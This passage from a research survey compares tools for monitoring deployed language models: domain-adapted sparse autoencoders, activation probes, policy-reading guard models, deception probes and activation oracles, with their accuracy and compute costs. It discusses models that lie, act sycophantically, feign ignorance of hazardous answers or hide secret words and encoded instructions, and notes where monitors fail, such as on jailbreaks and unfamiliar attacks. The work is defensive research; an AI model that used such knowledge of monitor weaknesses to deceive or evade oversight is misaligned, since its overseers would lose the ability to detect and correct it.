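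The comparison matched the number of features but not the training text, so it can't show whether the gain came from leaving out other subjects or from including so much medicine. A general SAE with the same questions mixed into its training data might close some of the gap. The paper doesn't describe any held-out test text, and the largest SAE had about one feature for every 47 training tokens, so some of the advantage could be memorisation. The paper also doesn't report how well the medical SAEs reconstruct ordinary text.

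### Adding a small SAE to a general one

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept the general SAE and trained a small second one to supply what it misses. The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the general SAE.
2. Run text from the new domain through the model and compute the general SAE's error, e = x − x̂.
3. Train the second SAE to read x and predict e.
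4. In use, add the two outputs, so that the reconstruction is x̂ + ê.

Suppose a chemistry text produces the activation (2, 1, 3) and the general SAE, which has no feature for the third direction, returns (2, 1, 0). The error is (0, 0, 3), so the second SAE learns a feature for the third direction and adds the missing part back. On ordinary text, where the third number is zero, that feature stays off, and the second SAE adds nothing because its output has no constant offset.

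In the experiments, the second SAE had 1,024 features and trained on a billion tokens from its domain. It typically added about five active features per token to the 50 or so in the general SAE. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B, the table shows the variance explained by this method and by two alternatives:

| SAE | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE alone | 57.1% | 45.5% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
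| With a second SAE for the domain | 71.6% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 71.7–71.9% |
| With 1,024 extra features trained directly | 72.6% | 74.1% | 77.0–77.4% | 70.8–71.6% |
| Fully retrained on the domain | 83.7% | 82.9% | 85.0% | 44.8–51.7% |

The last row shows how much a specialised SAE can lose outside its domain. Full retraining gave the best results in every domain, but explained variance on general text fell by 20 to 27 percentage points. The second SAE gained less in the domain but lost almost nothing outside it. Adding features to the general SAE worked about as well, but needed more active features per token and lost slightly more on general text.

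The size of the gain depends on what the general SAE already covers. The Qwen SAE was trained on mostly English web text, and on Russian the second SAE cut the model's loss from 4.72 to 2.06. This raised the typical probability of the correct next token from about 0.9% to 13%. With a Llama Scope SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, explained variance on Russian rose only from 65.7% to 71.3%, because the general SAE was already much better. Chemistry improved by about 15 points on both models.

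For a company with many customers, adding a second SAE for each domain is a compromise between training one SAE and training hundreds. The general SAE doesn't change, so existing alarms on its features give the same scores as before. Several added SAEs can also run together. With the chemistry, Russian and UN SAEs all active on Qwen, explained variance in each domain stayed within about a point of the result with only one added. But training an added SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by as much as 31%, and many customers won't have 100 million tokens of text.

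### Better reconstruction without better detection

Neither study built a detector, so neither shows that a domain-specific SAE would detect more harm. Lower reconstruction error didn't help in the earlier comparison on machine-written text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more direct test in 2025. They trained detectors for harmful intent on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They then tested the detectors on other datasets and on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some harmless test prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something like convert it to capitals.

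Google had not trained its original SAEs for this model on the model's chat replies. When the researchers continued training the SAEs on such replies, the best single feature became clearly better at detecting harmful intent, so training for the domain helped. A plain linear probe on the raw activations was still better, and nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used five or more SAE features came close to the probe but lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected them to lose less, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

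Part of the gap comes from information the SAE discards. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on 113 classification tasks. Its SAE detectors used the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, first from five kinds of ordinary classifier and then from those five plus the SAE detectors. The SAE detector scored best on 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding it also didn't help when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, SAE detectors often did worse than logistic regression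 on the activations. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

The results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest why. They trained SAEs while keeping one component, such as the feature directions, at or near its random starting values. On a test of how well a few features can classify text, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. If SAEs with a nearly random component classify text almost as well, a 15% gain in explained variance may improve classification very little.

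However, Smith and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues that found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder (SAE) detectors of biological misuse. Those detectors used each feature's highest activation across the whole prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar benefit on some tasks, but it disappeared when they compared the SAE detectors with attention probes.

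In a reply to the DeepMind results, Sam Marks argued that such tests are weak evidence of how well SAEs decompose activations, because even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a plain probe. He thinks a fairer test would let people use the feature labels to decide which features a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three tasks, with a language model ranking eight features by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. The test was small, but the method could be worth trying on a customer's traffic.

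The DeepMind team found SAEs useful for checking data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked only because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set didn't. The team removed this and other differences before training any of the detectors, so the plain probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an SAE. For now, the practical choice for a company is a plain probe for the alarm, with an SAE as an optional way to inspect the customer's data.

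### A guard model for finance, medicine and law

A guard model can fail in a specialist domain because it misinterprets the field's vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assigned value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is therefore asking for help with misleading accounts, but a general guard model might treat the request as one about hairdressing.

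In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for such cases. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three other language models labelled the prompts and replies. The final training set had 19,907 examples from finance, medicine and law and 36,746 general ones. The test set had 2,275 specialist examples. Researchers with banking experience checked only the finance labels.

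The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Guard model | Specialist prompts | Specialist replies | Public tests, prompts | Public tests, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% | 85.7% | 78.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% | 84.2% | 78.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 82.9% | 87.2% | 75.5% | 65.3% |
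| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3% | 9.3% | 68.4% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5% | 0.6% | 36.7% | 33.4% |

On replies, the lead over the strongest rival, Aegis-Guard, is 5.5 points. The 15.3-point lead emphasised in the paper is over WildGuard, a weaker rival.

Choi and colleagues also retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples. F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard, so the specialist data explains nearly all of the lead on prompts. On replies, F1 fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%, so something in the general data or the training must explain the lead there. The specialist examples may matter less for replies because a full reply describes the harm in words a general model can recognize, while a short question may refer to it only by a technical term.

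Even the gain on prompts may partly reflect the similarity between ExpGuard's training data and the test. The same process generated the specialist prompts in both, so ExpGuard was trained on thousands of examples in the test's style, while the other tools were trained on none. Some of those tools probably scored near zero because they apply different rules as well as because they can't interpret jargon. For example, ExpGuard's rules cover unqualified professional advice, which a general moderation service may not be designed to detect. A guard model that takes a written policy at run time could fix that mismatch without new training.

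ExpGuard lost nothing on public tests because two thirds of its training data was general. Removing the specialist examples lowered its public scores slightly, from 85.7% to 85.1% on prompts and from 78.5% to 77.9% on replies. It is a general guard model with three specialisms, and its results support adding specialist data to a shared tool more than building separate tools. The paper doesn't compare it with a model trained on finance alone.

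ExpGuard also needed training examples of specialist attacks. It was only marginally better than WildGuard on jailbroken versions of the specialist prompts. After the researchers added 270 such jailbreaks to the training data, it clearly beat every rival. They generated these with one of the attack methods used in the test, so the result is weaker evidence of how well ExpGuard would handle new kinds of attack.

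### One deception probe or several

Models can deceive by inventing facts, hiding knowledge or agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether each kind of deception needs its own probe.

The researchers trained each probe on an instruction pair (one honest instruction and one deceptive). They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B the same factual statement after each instruction, and the probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction had preceded the statement. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true.

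The general pair told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Other pairs described one of 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery or lying under pressure. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Three approaches had these average AUCs over ten test sets:

| Probe | Mean AUC |
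|---|---|
| General instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific pair for each test set | 0.797 |

The largest gain came on questions where the model had the facts but was under pressure to lie about them. The general probe had an AUC of 0.374 on these questions, worse than chance, and the best specific probe reached 0.697.

The 0.797 is too high an estimate for a real deployment because the researchers used the test results to pick each winning probe. When they picked the winner on one half of a test set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time. In a separate test on synthetic examples of each type of deception, the probe matched to that type beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but less reliably than the averages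 suggest.

Many of the 16 probes also detect nearly the same thing. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85. A company might therefore need only a handful of probes, which could also reduce false alarms. If 16 independent probes each flagged 1% of harmless replies, together they would flag about 15%.

Probes trained on examples from each test set did far better than any instruction pair, with AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Some of the gain may come from quirks of each dataset, but the result suggests that training on real examples of the target behaviour works better than using a well-chosen description of it.

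Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) present evidence for training a single probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others but was close to chance, at about 0.55, on two kinds of lying: changing an answer to agree with the user, and telling the truth after an instruction to be dishonest, which the researchers counted as a lie. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best specialised probes.

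A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a lie moves the activation by (1, 2) in one domain and by (1, −2) in another. A probe trained on the first domain has weights (1, 2), so in the second domain a lie changes its score by 1 − 4 = −3, and it ranks lies below honest answers. A probe trained on both domains has weights (1, 0) and gives lies a higher score in each, but it separates them less well than the first probe does in its own domain. If each coordinate also has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the first probe has an AUC of 0.94 in its own domain and 0.17 in the other, while the joint probe has 0.76 in both. In the real model, the joint probe separated lies from honest answers almost as well as single-domain probes did in their own domains.

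The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie, while Natarajan and colleagues' general probe was trained with only one generic instruction to deceive. Together, the results suggest that one probe can cover many kinds of deception if its training data includes them.

A harder question is whether a joint probe catches a kind of lie missing from its training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced. For Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on all datasets but one averaged about 0.92 on the dataset left out, excluding the hardest dataset. In that dataset, the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

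These denials are hard to classify because a lie and an honest answer can be the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." One existing probe, trained on a general instruction pair, had an AUC of 0.12 on this set. A similar probe at a middle layer ranked the lies well but caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

Al Zami and colleagues built a narrow tool for this case. They gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, and wrote the same denial after each, so the denial was a lie only when the model could answer. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Adding it to a broader deception detector left average performance level on the main model, raised it on two others and lowered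 it on the last. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer across languages. A probe trained on English lies had an AUC of 1.0 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Changing the language is an easier test than changing the kind of lie, so this result is a good reason to share a probe between countries but not between threats.

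### Narrow probes from a few harmful examples

A customer that wants its own probe may have thousands of harmless conversations and only a few harmful ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this situation with spam emails and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negative examples instead of an equal number raised the average AUC of their best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Doubling the positive spam examples with emails written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Adding enough generated emails to multiply the positive examples by ten or more made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

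The extra negative examples helped less outside the original domain. When the researchers applied the email probes to text messages, the AUC rose by only 0.012, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, both measures fell, recall by 6 points. A probe trained on one customer's harmless traffic may therefore work better for that customer but slightly worse for others.

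## Can one general monitor be adjusted to each context without retraining?

A company can give each customer its own rules without retraining by sending the customer's written policy to a guard model along with each message. This works less well for new kinds of traffic, and it doesn't work for tools that read a model's activations. For those, the company can share the activations and give each customer a small detector or threshold, but someone still has to test each one on that customer's model and traffic. A newer kind of tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, often works on lightly fine-tuned models but makes too many mistakes to use as an alarm.

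### One guard model for a pharmacy and a school

A policy-reading guard model receives a policy and some content, and returns a verdict. In the software that Mozilla.ai documents under the title *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message, and the model reasons about the content before ending its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. Suppose a pharmacy and a school write these policies:

- **Pharmacy:** Allow questions about doses, side effects and combinations of medicines. Flag requests for prescription medicines without a prescription.
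- **School:** Flag questions about taking medicines, so that the nurse can answer them. Flag requests to write homework. Allow questions about how medicines work.

A guard that followed each text exactly would give these verdicts:

| Message | Pharmacy | School |
|---|---|---|
| Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol? | SAFE | VIOLATION |
| How does ibuprofen reduce pain? | SAFE | SAFE |
| Write my essay on Macbeth. | SAFE | VIOLATION |
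| Where can I get codeine without a prescription? | VIOLATION | SAFE |

The last verdict for the school is a mistake in the policy, which doesn't mention buying drugs.

OpenAI first trained an internal model, Safety Reasoner, to do this by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight version of the same approach, in two sizes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies at once, in which an answer counted as correct only if it was right about every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and about 32% for the general models OpenAI used to make gpt-oss-safeguard.

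These scores look low partly because the test is strict. A model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would be right on all ten only 48% of the time. On ToxicChat, with a single short policy, the two models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, about 3 to 4 points above the general models.

### Unseen rules and unseen kinds of record

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested a rival guard model on rules it had not seen in training. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies with matching conversations. Many of the rules, such as "Do not give discounts", have nothing to do with safety. The separate test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and shares no rules with the training data.

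The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard had an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 20.9% for WildGuard and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are built around fixed harm categories, and they missed most violations even when given the policy in their recommended format. DynaGuard's higher score came from training on varied policies. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way but only on ordinary safety data scored 33.3%, while one trained only on the varied policies scored 75.4%.

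An F1 of 73.1% is only modestly better than the score of about 66% that a guard would get by flagging everything, because almost half the test conversations break their policy. The error rates are more informative. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran the test in *AdaGuard* and found that DynaGuard caught 69% of the violations and flagged 9% of the conversations that followed the policy. On a service where violations are rare, nearly all its flags would be false alarms.

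Feng and colleagues also built a test from records of AI agents using tools, called AdaptiveSafety, and trained their own guard, AdaGuard, on similar records. Some of the training examples keep the record and change the policy, so that the correct verdict flips. Others keep the policy and change what the agent did. The table shows accuracy on both tests, each of which is about half violations:

| Guard | DynaBench (chatbots) | AdaptiveSafety (agents) |
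|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Jev, a commercial model that rates each rule | 83.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, fixed categories | 51.9% | 58.9% |

DynaGuard coped with new rules but lost 16 points when the records came from agents, and AdaGuard lost 13 points in the other direction. So a policy-reading guard handles new rules better than new kinds of traffic. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar result from adding policies to a small guard's training data. The guard's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with the same kind of policies but barely changed on two others, including DynaBench.

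Customers should check a guard's accuracy on their own task, even in a familiar domain. *Jev-Guard* (2026), a guard with an editable tree of policies, was 92% accurate across about 80,000 labelled records. In one test of detecting security flaws in code, it was 97% accurate on single functions but 50% accurate on pairs of functions.

A change to the monitored model affects these guards only if it changes how the model writes. Most of them return only a verdict, so an operator who gets too many false alarms has no threshold to raise. Jev, however, returns a probability for each rule. Feng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, but a customer could choose another value.

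### Slow verdicts and badly written policies

The main objection to policy-reading guards is that they take more time and computing power per request and follow a bad policy as closely as a good one. The guard has to process the policy as well as the message, and many guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. *LPG* (2026) found that guards that reason are three to four times slower than those that don't. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

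The reasoning may not be necessary. When DynaGuard answers without reasoning first, its F1 falls only from 73.1% to 72.5%. A guard can also reason in its activations instead of in words. *RealGuard* (2026) cut the latency of an 8-billion-parameter guard from 792 to 57 milliseconds this way, and its F1 on requests rose from 81.0% to 82.8%. The slower guard in that comparison uses fixed harm categories, so the saving may be smaller for custom policies. Jev-Guard, which uses custom policies, completes a full review in about 240 milliseconds. Companies can also use the guard as the second stage of a cascade, or let it finish its review after the user receives the reply.

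The wording of the policy greatly affects a monitor's accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a guard that stops confidential information from leaking through coding assistants. On the same 927 prompts, the guard was 96.8% accurate with a policy in ordinary prose, 90.7% with the same content as structured data, and 64.6% with a one-line instruction. It was 61.4% accurate when irrelevant text of similar length replaced the policy, so the one-line instruction was barely better than no policy.

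Ready-made policies are a partial answer. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A school could start from these and add its rule about homework. The provider could also apply a minimum policy to all customers and let them add rules but not remove any, which would catch the codeine question that the school forgot to cover.

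A customer can also correct a policy in minutes if it notices the mistake. It can look for mistakes by running the same message under two policies that should give different verdicts, as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does with images. OpenAI warns that the guard's reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy, so reading it is a less reliable check.

Some developers still prefer to train the policy into the weights. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) is trained on a fixed policy of 14 categories and does not take a policy with each request, so changing its rules would require retraining.

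### Language models that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the monitored model with LoRA. The oracle works in three steps:

1. Run the monitored model on some text and save its activations at one layer.
2. Give the oracle a prompt containing a question and one placeholder token for each saved activation.
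3. Add the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, after its second layer, and let it answer.

An operator can change what this tool looks for by changing the question, much as a customer changes a guard's policy. The researchers trained oracles on four released chat models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5), using about a million examples. They then applied the oracles, without further training, to fine-tuned versions of the same models that contained hidden information:

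| Hidden information | Original chat model | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word the model hints at but never says | Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 4%, best earlier method that reads internals |
| An encoded instruction the model follows secretly | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52%, best earlier method that reads internals |
| Facts about invented people | three open models | about 14% | about 5%, same models without oracle training |

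The Claude Haiku oracle reached 35% on the invented people. So the oracles transferred to fine-tuned models and sometimes beat tools designed for the task, but they were wrong most of the time on two of the three tasks.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle trained on the original model worked better than new oracles trained on fine-tuned copies. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on each copy. On the copies that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the word game, the original model's oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret named it 35% of the time.

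A plausible explanation is that the secret word left a trace in almost all the activations an oracle saw during training but was almost never the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Information about the word still reached the oracle, since a linear probe on its internal activations could identify the word. Removing the fine-tuning from a group of middle layers made the oracle much more likely to name the word.

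The effect was smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiment covers only one model and five words. Still, it shows that dedicated training can make a tool worse at finding what an auditor most wants to find. The 94% is far above Karvonen and colleagues' 21% on the same game, but they used a different model and different prompts. Their secret-keeping models' training data was also 90% ordinary conversation, which probably made the word harder to find.

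### How much fine-tuning an activation reader can take

Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a related tool, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers train both models together to reconstruct activations accurately, so they need no labelled answers.

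Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took autoencoders trained on four released chat models and applied them to 20 secret-keeping versions of each. The table shows how the explained variance changed, in percentage points, relative to the original model:

| Original chat model | On prompts about the secret | On neutral prompts |
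|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10.1 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1.9 | +4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −4.5 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.9 | −7.5 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm to the old autoencoder on three of the four models. But the autoencoder was unusable on a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had undergone much heavier training on more than 5.5 trillion extra tokens.

Fine-tuning moved the activations three to five times as far on prompts about the secret as on neutral ones. A company that checks a customer's variant only on general prompts, and not on the customer's own subject, could therefore miss most of the damage.

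The researchers also subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt, and used the autoencoder to describe the difference. In tests on three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, an auditor using these descriptions scored 2.67 out of 5 for working out what the fine-tuning had done. An auditor with an activation oracle scored 3.18, and one that could only question the models scored 1.80. This method could help a company inspect a customer variant before deploying it, even if the tool is too unreliable to monitor live traffic.

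Reliability is the main problem with activation readers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and gave made-up details when they were prompted to be specific. Some of their successes came from reconstructing the nearby text, which a guard model could read directly.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and gave the oracle several layers to read, which made its answers more specific. They also found that some of the original Qwen oracle's errors came from its threshold. When asked whether a model was sycophantic, it nearly always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83, so an operator could get useful answers by setting a threshold on that gap.

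For open questions, an operator can ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. In the secret-word game, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer that met the threshold. It also requires ten times as many queries.

Bauer and colleagues also trained the oracle further on narrow tasks, but it never beat a simple linear probe. An oracle is therefore more useful for investigating something unexpected than for detecting a harm that the company can already name and label.

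### Shared activations with a small detector for each customer

For known harms, a company can share most of the system across customers. Any number of probes can read the same activations, and customers can use the same probes, changing only how they combine the scores and where they set the threshold.

Suppose the pharmacy and the school share a probe for questions about taking medicines and another for signs of self-harm. The pharmacy uses only the self-harm score, the school adds the two scores together, and both flag anything above 0.5:

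| Message | Medicine score | Self-harm score | Pharmacy total | School total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining two painkillers | 2 | −1 | −1 (allowed) | 1 (flagged) |
| Taking a deliberate overdose | 2 | 3 | 3 (flagged) | 5 (flagged) |
| How a painkiller works | −1 | −1 | −1 (allowed) | −2 (allowed) |

Neither customer had to train a probe. If the shared probes don't cover a customer's rule, the company can fit a new probe on the same activations. It can also adapt an existing probe with a few of the customer's examples, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

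This design can adapt to new traffic, but each customer's detector needs its own test on both harmless messages and harmful examples labelled under that customer's rules. A customer that chooses its own weights also needs test examples that it didn't use to choose them.

Fine-tuning can disrupt all the shared probes at once, but the company can also repair them together. The matrix that Duan used to map new activations back to the old coordinates doesn't depend on what a probe detects, so one matrix per layer can serve every probe on that layer. The company would still have to reset and test each probe's threshold.

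Choosing which tokens a probe reads can reduce the accuracy it loses when moved to another model. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved linear probes between base models and their fully trained versions. Probes that read tokens within the text lost little accuracy. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the loss grew with depth in every model and task, although newly trained probes still worked there. This fits the large losses that Duan found with last-token probes. A company that plans to share probes across customer variants should therefore have them read tokens within the text.

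Small detectors such as probes are poorly suited to rules with conditions. One of DynaGuard's sample rules allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. A probe can detect that a conversation is about returns, but probably not whether the order is too old. A shop could use the probe to find conversations about returns and send only those to a guard model that is given the rule.

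## What do the two approaches cost to build and maintain?

Training another probe costs very little, so a general probe saves less money than it seems to. Most of the expense is in testing, and a company has to test a shared probe on each customer's model and traffic, just as it would a dedicated one. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take far more computing power to train than probes do, so sharing them saves much more.

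A company pays to build a tool, label data, run the tool on every message and check it after each model update. The company is also worse off when the tool misses harm or wrongly blocks customers.

### Operations per token

A linear probe needs two operations for each number in an activation, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider a probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation:

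2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A guard model uses each of its parameters about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. With 4 billion parameters, that makes:

2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

The guard model therefore needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe. If the monitored model has 27 billion parameters, the guard adds about 15% to its computation and the probe adds less than 0.001%. The figure of 46 layers is only illustrative. Gemma 3 27B, the model named in the paper, has more layers, but doubling the number would change little. The guard estimate is too low for long texts because it omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones.

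More elaborate probes still take little compute. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9 at detecting harmful prompts, and a small neural network with 1.4 million parameters scored 88.2. The network uses at most about 2.8 million operations per token, or 0.035% of what the guard uses.

General and narrow probes take about the same compute to run, because each message goes through one probe either way. Even running 500 single-layer probes on every token would take only about 4 million operations per token. Memory is a bigger problem for narrow guard models. At two bytes per parameter, 500 separate guards with 4 billion parameters each would take up 4 terabytes, and many would be idle most of the time. Training a small LoRA add-on for each customer on one shared guard would avoid most of that memory use.

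### Reusing the main model's computation

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a company loses by choosing a cheaper monitor. They trained detectors to catch requests about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were harmful, and the researchers disguised many prompts with jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages.

Some of the detectors were separate classifiers of different sizes, the largest as big as the monitored model. Others reused the monitored model's own computation:

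- The running-average probe scores every token and takes the peak of a running average.
- The suffix probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the last token.
- The retrained layer is a copy of the model's final layer, trained to answer the same question. It shares all the earlier layers with the monitored model.

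Anthropic keeps its models' dimensions secret, so the costs of the running-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative:

| Detector | Added computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Running-average probe | 0.1% | between separate classifiers that add 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | similar to the running-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | slightly better than a separate classifier that adds 25% |

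The comparison averages recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving extra weight to the low rates that matter in production. Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve results. On text like the training data, the retrained layer did worse than separate classifiers with similar test results. It had an advantage on unfamiliar attacks, probably because it builds on a larger model's activations.

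These detectors can also screen traffic for a more expensive classifier. The cost of such a cascade is:

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

If the running-average probe passes 5% of harmless traffic to a classifier as large as the monitored model, the total compute is 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% of the monitored model's. With the retrained layer as the first stage, it is 9.25%. In the tests, both designs cut compute by more than a factor of ten without much loss of accuracy. Anthropic's production system now uses a probe as its first stage.

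The tests did not include attacks aimed directly at these detectors, so the results may be too optimistic. The smaller separate classifiers might also have done better with more training.

The company saves on running costs but has more to check after each update, because a retrained layer, like a probe, depends on the model's activations.

### Training an SAE

*Gemma Scope* shows how much compute a full set of SAEs can take. Its main release has more than 400, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training them took over 20% of the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. According to Google's announcement, this was about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. At that rate, training a full set for each of 500 customer variants would take about 75 times the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

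Storage is a large expense too. Each activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, which the researchers stored at four bytes each. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer therefore takes about 115 terabytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, or 22,500 terabytes. Keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days still cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

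A company that needs an SAE at only one layer would pay much less. When training an SAE with 131,000 features on eight TPUv3 chips, Google could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours, not counting the time to produce the activations.

Adapting an existing SAE is quicker still. The adapted Mistral SAE described earlier needed 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for training from scratch. If training time here fell by the same ratio, 24 hours would become about nine minutes. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind adapted all its chat-model SAEs this way for that release, which covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models.

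McDougall and colleagues don't give the total compute or storage used for Gemma Scope 2, but they say that full sets of SAEs still take a lot of resources compared with probes. Tools that read several layers at once are especially demanding, because doubling the number of layers quadruples the computation in a straightforward implementation. The team made the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by computing only with the active features.

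An SAE for a small model can also be a starting point for a larger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this in three steps:

1. Run the same text through both models, then fit one map from the small model's activations to the large model's and another in the opposite direction.
2. Multiply these maps into the small model's SAE, so that it reads and reconstructs the large model's activations.
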